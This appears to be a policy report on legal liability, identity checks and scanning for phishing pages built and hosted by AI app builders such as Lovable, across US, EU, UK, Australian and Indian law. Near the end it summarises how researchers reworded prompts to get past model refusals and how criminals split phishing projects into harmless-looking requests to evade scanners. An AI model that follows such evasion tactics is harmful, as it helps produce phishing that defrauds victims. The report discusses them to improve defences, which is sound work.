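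Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Minnesota's law against nudify apps, and a judge asked why it had waited three months if the matter was urgent, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). Techdirt dislikes such apps but argues that the law isn't narrowly tailored. Three teenagers from Tennessee are suing xAI in California, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned photos of them into sexual images. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test Section 230. It could be a clearer test than the Meta cases because the teenagers say that xAI's own AI made the unlawful images.

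For phishing, the most relevant federal measure is the FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024. It forbids posing as a business or government agency, so it covers the criminals behind the UPS page but not Lovable. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to companies that provide goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer will use them for impersonation. Under that wording, Lovable would have had to act on Proofpoint's report, and perhaps on the project's name alone. The FTC scheduled a hearing for January 2025 but did not adopt the proposal that year.

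The FTC has also retreated from a similar theory in an AI case. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, on the grounds that Rytr had supplied the means of deception. The agency later set the order aside, saying the order "unduly burdens AI innovation" (quoted in Villanueva).

### The White House framework

The Trump administration wants Congress to limit liability under state law as well. Its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on 20 March 2026, has no legal force of its own but recommends that states not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

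A phishing page is a clear example of unlawful use by a third party. If Congress enacted the recommendation, Lovable would probably argue that the law blocked negligence claims over such pages. A victim could reply that Lovable is more than a developer because it also publishes the page. The outcome would depend on how Congress defined "developer" and whether a claim about hosting counted as a claim about a model.

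State rules could run into the same problem. Tran expects narrow product design requirements to survive, but thinks developers could challenge broader duties, such as continuous monitoring, by arguing that they impose liability for what users do. A state could probably require a platform to provide a working form for reporting phishing. A duty to scan every published app each day would be easier to challenge, even though Lovable says it already does this voluntarily.

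The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI companies in federal court over defective products. It would help phishing victims only if its definition of harm included stolen money and a court agreed that an app builder is defective when it writes a fake login page on request.

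## What do European law and other national laws require?

Lovable is a Swedish company, so most of its legal duties to deal with abuse of the apps it hosts come from the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. The Act covers companies that carry or store other people's information. It also applies to American companies such as Replit and Vercel if they have a significant number of users in an EU country or aim their services at one. A host that ignores a phishing report usually keeps its protection from liability under Section 230, but can lose it under the DSA.

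### The hosting exemption

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosting services, which store information "provided by, and at the request of" a user, from liability for illegal content they don't know about. Once a host knows about the content, it stays exempt only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove it or block access to it. The Act sets no deadline in hours.

When a victim sues for damages, the host also loses the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Someone who lost money to the fake UPS page could argue that the project's name, "ups-flow-harvester", was such a fact, but would have to show that Lovable was aware of the name before Proofpoint reported it. Knowing in general that phishers use its service isn't enough to make a host liable.

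Even without the exemption, Lovable wouldn't automatically be liable. The Act only determines when a host can't be liable, and other laws determine when it is. Swedish law, for example, generally makes someone pay for a purely financial loss only if they caused it by committing a crime. As in California, a phishing victim could show that the exemption doesn't apply and still lose the case.

Courts and authorities can order even an exempt host to remove specific content or identify a customer. But an order for customer information covers only what the host has already collected, which for a free Lovable account may be little more than an email address.

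### No general duty to scan

Article 8 bans any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. As long as Lovable counts as an ordinary host, Sweden can't require it to check every published app for phishing. Lovable may still run its daily scan voluntarily, and under Article 7 a host doesn't lose the exemption just because it scans in good faith. In *Bouck*, by contrast, the judge thought a jury could treat Meta's automated review as evidence of what Meta knew.

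Courts can still order a platform to search for something specific. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical and nearly identical copies of an unlawful post about an Austrian politician. A court could probably also order Lovable to find copies of the UPS template, which would be useful because any user could copy it. But somebody would first have to discover the template and go to court, and most phishing campaigns end long before a judge could hear the case.

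The ban means honest customers don't have everything they build put through a compulsory filter. It also means a phishing page nobody has reported can stay online without the host breaking the law.

### Duties for every host

Under Article 16, every host must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A proper notice includes the exact address, the reasons, the reporter's name and email, and a statement of good faith. The host is then treated as knowing about the illegal content if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A report on the fake UPS page, with a screenshot, would easily pass that test, but a report on a page with only an arithmetic puzzle might not, unless the report also showed the fake Microsoft login behind the puzzle.

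The host has to confirm receipt of a report, decide on it in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the reporter what it decided. In the FreePhish study, free website builders removed fewer than a third of the phishing pages that researchers reported to them. A European host with that record would now have trouble claiming the liability exemption for the reported pages it left up.

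Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a host that removes a page or closes an account to give the customer a clear statement of reasons, including whether software made the decision and how to challenge it. The rule doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a host probably doesn't have to send a statement to the owner of fifty identical phishing pages.

Article 18 requires a host to tell the police or judicial authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Card theft normally doesn't qualify, so Lovable could delete the UPS page, keep the account details and the address of the criminals' Telegram channel, and report none of it to the police.

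All but the smallest companies must also publish a yearly report with the number of notices, the median time to act on them and the error rate of any automated tools. Automattic, which runs the website builder WordPress.com, publishes its notices in *EU Notices of Illegal Content*. Similar reports from the AI builders would fill some of the gaps in the public figures, though they wouldn't show how many people visited a phishing page before its removal.

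In Sweden, the Post and Telecom Authority coordinates enforcement under a national law that took effect on 1 December 2024, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

### Host or online platform?

The Act imposes extra duties on "online platforms", which are hosts that also disseminate users' information to the public. Social networks and marketplaces are the standard examples.

| Duty | Who has it | Are small firms exempt? |
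|---|---|---|
| Accept notices and decide on them (Article 16) | Every host | No |
| Explain removals to the customer (17) | Every host | No |
| Report threats to life or safety (18) | Every host | No |
| Publish a yearly report (15) | Every host | Yes |
| Handle complaints free of charge, with staff involved (20) | Online platforms | Yes |
| Give priority to trusted flaggers (22) | Online platforms | Yes |
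| Suspend repeat offenders after a warning (23) | Online platforms | Yes |
| Collect and check traders' identity details (30) | Online platforms where consumers buy from traders | Yes |

Publishing an app at a lovable.app address arguably fits the definition, because anyone with the link can open it. The Act's introductory text excludes web hosting from the online platform category when dissemination to the public is only a minor, ancillary feature, but publishing is hardly minor for Lovable, whose customers mostly want a live website. It also excludes web hosting that serves as infrastructure for somebody else's site. On a close reading, though, that exclusion concerns what visitors add to the site, such as bookings with the dog groomer, and not the site itself.

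Lovable probably counts only as a host for these pages, since visitors come to the dog groomer's website and don't browse Lovable. A public gallery where visitors can look through other people's projects and copy them would be different, because it works much like a social network for software. The Act applies its rules to each service separately, so the platform duties would cover only the projects in the gallery. The UPS template, a public project, could have fallen under those duties if a gallery displayed it, but the phishing page that victims reached from an email would still fall under the rules for hosts.

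Losing the platform duties matters less for phishing than it might seem. A trusted flagger is an expert organisation whose notices get priority. Bird & Bird lists two in Sweden, the children's rights group ECPAT Sweden and the Swedish Theft Prevention Association. Priority could save hours if a phishing specialist had the status. The rule on repeat offenders works poorly against phishing because it applies only to users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and it requires a warning first, which a phisher with throwaway accounts can ignore. The complaints system would mainly help honest customers whose apps a scanner had wrongly flagged.

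The identity rule requires marketplaces to obtain a trader's name, address, identity document and payment account details, and to make their best efforts to check them, before the trader can sell to consumers there. A shop built with Lovable sells through its own website rather than a marketplace, so the rule probably doesn't apply, even if the shop is fake.

A company counts as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and either its turnover or its balance sheet is no more than €10 million. It stays exempt from the platform duties for 12 months after it outgrows these limits. Lovable announced more than $100 million in annualised revenue in July 2025, so it can't rely on the exemption for long, if at all. The exemption matters more for new builders, since a host can attract a lot of phishing soon after it starts offering free subdomains, as happened to GitBook.

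### Does writing the page defeat the exemption?

*Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the Court of Justice has long distinguished neutral hosts from active ones. In L'Oréal v. eBay (2011), sellers had used eBay to offer L'Oréal products without permission. The Court held that eBay would lose the liability exemption for any offers it had helped to promote or present better, because this help gave it knowledge of the offers or control over them.

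Lovable does far more than improve the presentation of a customer's page. But in YouTube and Cyando (2021), a case about pirated music and other works, the Court was more generous to hosts. It held that a platform could index uploads automatically, offer a search function and recommend videos without losing the exemption. *To Host or Not to Host* describes the protection as "seemingly widening" in the Court's cases.

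The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the exemption in June 2026. One of the companies involved, Coyote, runs a driving app that passes on users' warnings about roadside checks. According to the Court's *Information society services* (2026), a provider that uses an algorithm to decide whether, how and in what order to pass on users' information controls that information, so it isn't exempt. A provider can have such control without knowing about a given illegal item, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*.

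The ruling interprets the older e-Commerce Directive, which Article 6 of the DSA largely copies. Morrison Foerster's lawyers doubt that it applies straightforwardly to the DSA, which regulates recommendation algorithms on the assumption that platforms using them are still exempt. In any case, the criminal who sends the emails, not Lovable, decides who sees a phishing page. The ruling is a bigger threat to a gallery that ranks projects.

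The more serious problem for Lovable is that its AI writes the page, and the exemption doesn't cover information that comes from the host itself. The legal scholars Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo point out in *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that users of generative AI provide only the prompt. On that view, a customer who types one sentence about a parcel-tracking page hasn't provided the page. Lovable would answer that the customer ordered the page, could edit every line of it and chose to publish it.

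Two German courts have disagreed about a similar question. On 28 May 2026, in a case about allegedly defamatory statements, a Munich court held that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, were Google's own content and that Article 6 didn't protect them. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes this reasoning as treating the summaries as "authorship rather than retrieval". The ruling was a preliminary injunction and remained open to appeal. Four days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it reasoned that users understand the results as summaries of other websites and that the search company only provides the technical framework.

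Neither case applies directly to an app builder. The Munich court relied partly on how an average user would understand the summary, and someone who opens a fake UPS page thinks it comes from UPS, not Lovable. The Berlin court relied on the information having come from other websites, whereas Lovable's system writes new text and code. The exemption looks weakest for a page that the AI wrote from a one-sentence prompt and the customer never edited, and much safer for code that the customer pasted in.

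A court could find that Lovable hosts the page but plays too active a role to keep the liability exemption. Lovable would still have to handle notices and explain removals, because the Act treats those duties separately from liability. The court could instead find that the page isn't information from a user. Lovable then wouldn't be hosting it in the legal sense, and the duty to handle notices might not cover it. That would be odd, because the companies most involved in making phishing pages would have fewer duties under the Act than companies that merely store them.

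Bassini and Palumbo would avoid this by bringing generative AI under the DSA, including both its duties and its liability exemption. That would at least make it certain that people can report a page to an app builder and get a decision. But a builder whose AI wrote a convincing fake bank login page on request would not be liable to the victims until somebody reported the page or the builder otherwise found out about it.

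A platform that plays an active role could also lose the protection of the ban on general monitoring. According to Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, the June 2026 ruling means that only neutral providers can rely on the ban. If Lovable's AI made it more than a neutral host, Sweden could perhaps require it to scan every app. France or Germany would normally have to notify the European Commission and ask Sweden to act before imposing such a duty on Lovable.

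### Checks before publication

Data protection law has already created a duty to check content in advance. In August 2018, somebody posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, publi24.ro, falsely saying that a woman was offering sexual services and including her photographs and phone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host.

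The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the woman's argument on 2 December 2025. According to its *Data protection* (2025), Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning it shared responsibility for how and why the data appeared online. A marketplace in that position must identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and otherwise refuse to publish unless another legal exception applies. It must also take measures against the copying of these advertisements. The hosting exemption doesn't remove any of these duties.

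The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had recommended nearly the opposite. In the Advocate General's opinion, a marketplace needn't systematically check advertisements before publication, but it should verify who its advertisers are (Euronews, 2025).

*Russmedia* would do little about phishing. The UPS page collected its victims' data but didn't need to publish anyone's, and card numbers aren't legally "sensitive" data, such as data about health, sex life or political opinions. The ruling matters more for a fake escort page or a collection of stolen intimate photographs at a lovable.app address.

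It is uncertain whether Lovable would be a controller of those pages. Lorna Woods, a law professor, explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) that the Court relied on Russmedia's broad rights to reuse and pass on advertisements, and on its acceptance of anonymous ones. The Court didn't make clear how many of these features a service must have to count as a controller. A host that stores a site purely on the customer's instructions is usually only a "processor", with lighter duties. A victim could reply that Lovable accepts accounts with little more than an email address, and that the badge on free pages advertises Lovable. That case seems weaker than the one against Russmedia, but it could succeed.

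Lawyers also disagree about how far the ruling reaches. VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) rejects the claim that the ruling ends the hosting exemption. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *EU*, acknowledge that the facts are unusual but see little in the judgment to keep its reasoning from applying to ordinary posts on all platforms. Woods adds that the Court relied on the wording of the e-Commerce Directive, which describes its relationship with data protection law differently than the DSA does.

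If a builder had this duty, it would have to inspect every page for sensitive data, including a patients' support group's page and a local party's list of candidates. The Court said this wasn't general monitoring but, as Woods notes, didn't explain why. Honest users would bear much of the burden. For example, a volunteer might need written consent from a dozen patients before putting their stories online.

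Starting 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Morrison Foerster. The ban applies most clearly to whoever offers a "nudify" app. Its requirements for the app-building platform that generated the app's code are less clear.

### Britain, Australia and India

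The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where one user can encounter content that another user created or shared. Its regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that this includes services where people create chatbots and make them available to other users. The Act therefore probably covers an AI builder with a public gallery. It is less certain that the Act covers individual websites, because a visitor to the dog groomer's site may not count as a user of Lovable.

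The Act requires the services it covers to assess the risk of illegal content, including fraud, and to take proportionate steps to prevent and remove it. The DSA requires less of an ordinary host. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the service. Blocking all of lovable.app would take every legitimate app on it offline for British visitors, so a court should be very reluctant to order it.

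As introduced in February 2025, a separate UK measure, the Crime and Policing Bill, would let police and other agencies ask a court to suspend a domain name or IP address for up to 12 months if criminals were using it for serious crime. This power would work well against a lookalike domain that a phisher had registered. If the phishing page were on a shared domain, suspending the domain would also take down the other pages there, as a registrar's suspension would.

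Australia's Scams Prevention Framework comes closest to a general duty to fight scams. The companies it covers will have to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, and have internal governance for doing so. Most of these duties start on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention and a right for victims to sue.

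Australia's Scams Prevention Framework doesn't cover app builders. In May 2026, the government chose banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms as the first sectors. The platforms are limited to instant messaging, internet search and social media, according to the *SPF Submission* (2026) from DECA, a digital-asset industry group. More stages will follow, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), so the government could add web hosts or app builders later. For now, if an Australian followed a link in a text message to a phishing page on Lovable, the telecoms company and the bank could have duties under the framework, but Lovable would have none.

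The framework might still help the victim more than a takedown would. The government has proposed automatic compensation for verified losses below A$3,000. A builder outside the framework wouldn't contribute to that compensation, however many of the phishing pages it hosted.

India sets short deadlines for removing content. Its Information Technology Act regulates intermediaries, including web-hosting providers, so it probably covers app-building platforms as hosts. Since February 2026, intermediaries have had three hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice, down from 36. For some complaints about intimate images, they have two hours.

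The three-hour deadline is short enough to matter for phishing, but it runs only from when the official order arrives, not from when a bank or a company like Proofpoint reports the page. Getting the order could take longer than the whole phishing campaign. The deadline also leaves a small builder hardly any time to check whether an order names the right page, especially at night, so its safest response is to remove whatever the order names and deal with the customer's objections afterwards.

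## Do checks at sign-up keep abusers out?

Most of the duties described so far begin once a phishing page is online. Checks at sign-up could prevent thefts that happen before even a fast takedown. The best evidence on whether they work comes from domain name registration, where checks have driven criminals away from the companies that introduced them. But nobody has shown that the total amount of phishing or spam fell as a result.

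### From an email address to a passport

| Check | What it costs a phisher | How phishers get round it | Honest users it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed email | Almost nothing | Throwaway mailboxes | Very few |
| Confirmed phone | A little money per number | Temporary numbers | People who share a phone or won't give out their number |
| Payment card | A working card | Stolen or prepaid cards | Teenagers and people without a bank card |
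| Limits on new accounts | More accounts for the same number of pages | Opening many accounts, or buying old ones | Teachers and agencies with many small projects |
| Delayed publishing | Waiting | Opening accounts in advance | Anyone with a deadline, or a workshop that ends at five |
| Identity document | A usable identity and some risk of arrest | Stolen documents, or paying someone to sign up | People without papers, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous |

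People who steal card numbers can use them to pass a sign-up check that requires a payment card. The check still adds some work for them, because a stolen card may stop working at any time.

Some AI builders don't even verify users' email addresses. Unit 42 found a popular one that let people publish without verifying an email address or phone number, and criminals were using it for phishing in May 2025. Malwarebytes reported in February 2026 that some builders still didn't require email verification, so a criminal who lost one account could open another. Lovable told Proofpoint in 2025 that it planned to add account-level protections that autumn to identify fraudulent users and block them before they did harm.

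### What phishers look for in a registrar

The most thorough study of sign-up conditions is *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), which ICANN funded. The researchers took phishing addresses that appeared on three blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024 and narrowed them to 14,474 domains that phishers had registered themselves, through 31 registrars. They recorded the price, any discount and the free extras for each domain. They also tested the registrars' sign-up pages, for example by entering an email address without an @ sign.

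Their first statistical model estimates how many phishing domains each combination of registrar and domain ending attracts, with the other features held constant:

| Feature | Associated change in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Price lower by $1 | 6.6% more |
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 30% more |
| Software can register domains or open accounts automatically | 401% more |
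| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% fewer |
| Free security certificate | 81% fewer |

The last row is a reason to be careful with the others, because it's hard to see why a free certificate would put phishers off. Only 235 of the domains came with a free certificate and only 254 with free hosting, so both estimates may reflect the habits of one or two registrars. The model also doesn't account for the registrars' size. A big registrar probably has more customers of every kind and is more likely to offer automated registration, which could explain part of the 401%.

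The 70% figure for email and phone checks is also weaker than it looks. Of the 31 registrars, 26 already sent a confirmation email, and phishers still used those registrars. Only six confirmed phone numbers.

A second model compares the phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones. Only discounts and restrictions made a clear difference. Each extra dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by 19%. Price and payment method had no clear effect, presumably because honest people like cheap domains too.

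ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) concludes that restrictions "did not appear to deter legitimate registrants", but that looks wrong if the two models are taken at face value. If restrictions cut phishing domains by 63% but the odds of a domain being malicious by only 19%, honest registrations must also be lower, by more than half. The models differ too much for this to be a proper estimate. Some of the restricted domain endings are also open only to lawyers or residents of one region, and would have fewer customers whatever paperwork they required. Still, the paper itself is more cautious than ICANN and says restrictions may put off honest people who want a quick registration.

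Checking domain names for obvious impersonation of well-known brands would inconvenience honest users very little. Nosyk and colleagues tried to buy names containing "office365-my-account" and "facebook-login-page", and only two registrars refused. Another registrar automatically suggested facebook-login-page.company, describing it as suitable for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

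None of these percentages applies to free subdomains, because Nosyk and colleagues removed subdomain providers from their data. A lovable.app address is already free, so there is no discount to withdraw. They cite an earlier study in which domain endings that were given away had 331 times as many phishing domains as endings that charged. That suggests charging anything at all may matter more than raising an existing price. But Meta accused Freenom, the best-known free provider, of ignoring complaints, so price may not have been the only attraction.

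### China's rule change and the move to .ru

In 2007 and 2008 China's registry sold .cn domains for one yuan, or about 15 US cents, and asked for little documentation. Spammers used them as throwaway addresses. On 14 December 2009 the registry began requiring paper documents, and the lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10. Applicants needed a business licence and an identity card, according to Krebs on Security (2010), and private individuals could no longer register a .cn domain.

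Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked what the spammers did next. The researchers collected spam from decoy mailboxes, compared it with a blocklist, and looked up the registration dates of a sample of 1,000 advertised domains. New spam registrations under .cn nearly disappeared within days, but the total volume of spam didn't change. The spammers turned to Russia's .ru, which they had rarely used before, and from mid-January registered about as many domains there as they once had under .cn.

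The spammers also had a stockpile of old .cn domains, which they kept using for about six weeks after they stopped buying new ones. They then switched to .ru within a week. A phisher could likewise open a few hundred accounts on an app-building platform before a new check takes effect, so the platform would also need to check existing accounts when their owners next publish an app.

Price and paperwork changed together, so the study can't show which of them drove the spammers out. It also ends in mid-March 2010, two weeks before Russia was due to introduce a similar rule, so it doesn't show what happens when the place spammers move to tightens its rules too. The effect on .cn may not have lasted. In 2025 ICANN described .cn as still among the most abused domain endings, despite its identity checks.

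### Denmark's identity checks

Denmark had a problem with fake and counterfeit web shops. In November 2017, a study for DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk, found that 3,075 active .dk shops, or 6.73% of the total, were probably scams. The registry then began to check identities. According to Punktum dk, which runs the registry, Danes use the national electronic ID, while foreigners go through a risk assessment and have to send documents if they seem risky.

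By the end of March 2018, the number of suspected scam shops had fallen to 475, or 1.03%. The registry then tightened its checks on foreigners, and the number fell to about 50, or 0.12%, according to DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*. The checks almost certainly caused most of the decline, because the registry shut down the domains of people who couldn't or wouldn't prove who they were. SIDN's *How eIDs are improving security on the Danish internet* reports that Danish police estimated the checks saved them three person-years of investigation in 2018 alone.

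The figures don't show where the scammers went. A fake shop can sell to Danes from a .com address. The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale compared six European registration processes and found that Germany's registry checked no identities.

Punktum dk contacted 953 domain holders about abuse in 2025, out of some 1.3 million .dk domains. That is a better figure than another it cites, that only 7 of the 3,578 domains Danish telecoms companies block under court orders end in .dk. The court-order figure has little to do with phishing, because almost all of those orders concern intellectual property or gambling and only four concern security.

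Denmark had two advantages that Lovable lacks. Its domains weren't free. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that the cheapest cost $9 to $10. Most of its customers also already had a government-backed electronic ID that a computer could check in seconds. Lovable's users live all over the world, so it would often have to ask for a photograph of a passport and pay someone to look at it.

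### Laws that already demand identity

India requires some hosting companies to verify their customers' identities. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) apply to data centres and to providers of virtual private networks, cloud services and virtual servers. These companies must record each customer's validated name, address and phone number, their reason for using the service, and the email and IP addresses they used at sign-up. They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The government gave them until 25 September 2022 to set up the validation, according to Legality Simplified.

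An AI builder with its own hosting might count as a cloud service provider, a term the directions don't define. They also don't say how a provider should validate a name, and they list acceptable documents, such as a passport or driving licence, only for cryptocurrency businesses.

China requires anyone who runs a website on a server in the mainland to register it with the authorities, through the hosting company, before it goes live. An app builder couldn't offer two-click publishing under such a rule.

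Article 28 of NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, requires domain registries and registrars to keep accurate details of domain holders and have procedures for verifying them. Denmark's version took effect in stages, in July 2025 and January 2026, and covers other domain endings as well as .dk, according to Punktum dk's *Implementation of NIS2*. OpenSRS's *DK NIS2* says holders of .dk domains who don't comply can lose them. But Article 28 applies to registered domain names, so it doesn't require anyone to know who made a page at a lovable.app address.

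The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal's definition of the services covered, quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), includes free and trial offerings on which customers can run their own software, so it would arguably have covered Replit and Vercel. In practice, both companies would have had to question every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

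Under the proposal, the government could exempt a provider from identity checks if it ran a satisfactory programme for deterring abuse, JD Supra reports. That seems a sensible option for an app builder, which can learn more from a customer's request than from a passport. In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition asked for clearer guidance on what such a programme would involve.

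The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders. President Trump revoked the later one, on AI, in January 2025, but the requirement for customer checks comes from the earlier one, issued in January 2021, so the department could still revive the proposal.

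### When does phishing stop paying?

A check makes phishing unprofitable when it costs more than the page brings in. Suppose a page collects ten sets of card details, roughly the average for the fake shops that Sicuranext traced. If each set sells for $5 and sending the messages costs $10, the page earns $40 before the cost of the account. Suppose also that the platform closes each account after one page. All the prices here are invented:

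| Check | Cost of one usable account | Profit from stolen cards | Profit from a company login worth $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $0.05 | $39.95 | $489.95 |
| Phone | $1 | $39 | $489 |
| Payment card | $10 | $30 | $480 |
| Identity document | $60 | −$20 | $430 |

Card theft stops being profitable once an account costs more than $40, and only the identity check raises the cost above that. None of the checks in the table would stop someone who steals company logins.

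The result also depends on how many pages each account can publish. If the platform takes down the first page but leaves the account open for a second, the identity check costs only $30 per page, and card theft is profitable again. Limits on new accounts work best with a check that makes each account expensive, because a phisher who needs a hundred accounts pays only $5 if the platform requires just email confirmation.

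Phishers' spending gives a rough idea of what they earn. Nearly half of the domains in Nosyk and colleagues' data cost $2 or less, but usps.bar cost $69. If the phisher paid with their own money, that one address must have been worth at least that much. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that price matters less to phishers with plenty of stolen cards or cryptocurrency.

However, a phisher may leave a platform that is still profitable just because another service is cheaper. With domains on sale for $2, a check that costs $3 might send many card thieves elsewhere, unless a trusted lovable.app address is worth the extra dollar to them. In this example, every builder, free host and registrar would have to impose a cost of over $40 to make the same crime unprofitable everywhere. Abusers moving elsewhere is probably why the results for .cn and .dk looked so good from inside the registries.

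Identity checks also turn away honest users. Suppose 100,000 people sign up, including 200 phishers. If a check stops 150 of the phishers but one honest user in ten gives up, the platform loses 9,980 honest users, or about 67 for each phisher stopped. Many of them would only have been trying the product out. Others might be teenagers, refugees without papers, or volunteers building a site for a women's shelter who don't want their names on file.

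Those who stay have to trust the platform with their documents. A company that keeps passport scans for five years, as a provider might under a rule like India's, is a target for thieves. Stolen scans can help criminals pass identity checks on other platforms. DNS Belgium, the registry for .be, reports that fraudsters already register domains with other people's details, which leaves an innocent person's name attached to the scam. Nosyk and colleagues expect more of this, and more hacking of legitimate sites, if every registry demands proof of identity. An electronic ID like Denmark's reduces the risk, because it can confirm a name without giving the platform a copy of a passport.

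### Checking only the risky apps

Belgium's domain registry scores each new .be registration with software called RegCheck and asks for proof of identity only if the registration looks suspicious. The domain then stays inactive until its owner provides that proof. Fraudulent registrations fell by 30% in the first seven months, compared with the same months a year earlier, according to DNS Belgium's *Blocking suspicious domains before they go live* (2025).

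The scoring is fairly crude. A researcher at the registry says that holding back about 30% of registrations finds about 80% of the fraudulent ones. If one registration in a hundred is fraudulent, then for every 100 registrations the registry stops about 29 honest people and catches, on average, less than one fraudster. It can choose a less strict setting, which stops fewer honest people but misses more fraud. At different times it has reported checking about 7% and 15 to 20% of new registrations.

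Unlike a registry, an app-building platform can see what an app does. A page that asks for a password or a card number might need an identity check, but a dog groomer's page of photographs and opening hours doesn't.

In the web archive search described earlier, about 22% of Lovable projects stored data with Supabase, so suppose that a fifth of honest users build something that triggers the check. Of the 99,800 honest users in the example, 19,960 would face the check and about 2,000 would give up. Most phishers would still face it, since about 86% of the phishing addresses in the FreePhish study had a field for a password or card number. With the same success rate as before, the check would stop 129 phishers, and about 15 honest users would give up for each phisher stopped, instead of 67.

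The check could be even narrower for card numbers. Honest shops rarely need to handle these themselves, because payment firms supply the form and check the seller. A platform could refuse to publish any other card form from an unverified account, which would affect very few hobbyists. That rule would have applied to the fake UPS page. Passwords are more difficult because every app with user accounts needs them. But most honest apps can use a standard login system, so the platform could require the check only for apps that store or forward passwords themselves.

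Phishers would respond to a check on forms by putting the form on another site. The Lovable pages in the Microsoft, Aave and invoice campaigns already worked this way, so the check would have missed all three. Extending it to every page that links to another site would catch them, but it would also flag almost every honest site. A short delay for new accounts whose page only sends visitors to another domain would be easier to justify.

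A check at sign-up would also come too early. Maarten Bosteels, who heads research at DNS Belgium, points out that a domain can be harmless when someone registers it and host a fraudulent shop a few weeks later. A Lovable user can make the same change with one request, so the platform would have to check the user when the card form first appears, even if the account is a year old.

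## Can scanning catch malicious apps without blocking honest ones?

To check users when a card form first appears, a platform has to inspect what they build. It can scan the request, the code the AI writes, the finished page before publication, and the live page afterwards. Each scan misses different things. In published tests, the scanners that catch most phishing also flag so many honest sites that, on a large builder, they would probably flag far more honest projects than malicious ones. A platform could reduce that imbalance by checking a small group of risky pages more closely than the rest.

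### Requests and code

Criminals are most likely to reveal their intent in what they ask the AI to build. The people behind the DeepSite pages asked in writing for cloaking, which shows scanners a different page from the one visitors see, and few honest users need that. A platform that scans requests can also block a malicious page before it is created.

Most requests are less revealing. Ji and colleagues tested 14 models, which answered 96.8% of prompts. Most of the prompts asked for something like a website that looks like Facebook's, without mentioning phishing. The researchers had reworded many prompts to get past refusals, and four of the models had no safeguards, so a careful builder should refuse more of them. But a student practising web design could make the same request for a site that looks like Facebook's.

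A model can limit abuse even when it doesn't refuse a prompt. GPT 5 refused more often than the other models, turning down 24% of the prompts about Wells Fargo. When it answered, it often left out the brand's name or wrote code that redirected visitors without saving their passwords. Overall, it produced a page that saved a test password for about 27% of prompts, compared with 85% for the older GPT 4.1.

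A criminal can also split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. Asking for a login page is ordinary, and so is asking for a particular company's colours or for form entries to go to an outside address. A scanner that checks each message separately will miss the combination. To catch it, a scanner has to check the whole conversation and the resulting project, and even then it can't detect steps the criminal takes elsewhere.

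The code shows what a page does with the information people type. In the UPS project, the code would have shown card details going to Telegram. That is very suspicious on a page with a courier's name, though an honest dog groomer might have bookings sent to Telegram too. The code also contains any cloaking instructions in the project.

Comparing an app's code with known phishing pages works less well when AI can rewrite the code. KELA reports that criminals regenerate their code to get past detection. Hackread's *Hackers Exploit Vercel GenAI to Mass-Produce Convincing Phishing Sites* reports that Vercel's AI produces a slightly different version each time and that a criminal can quickly replace a page the host has removed.

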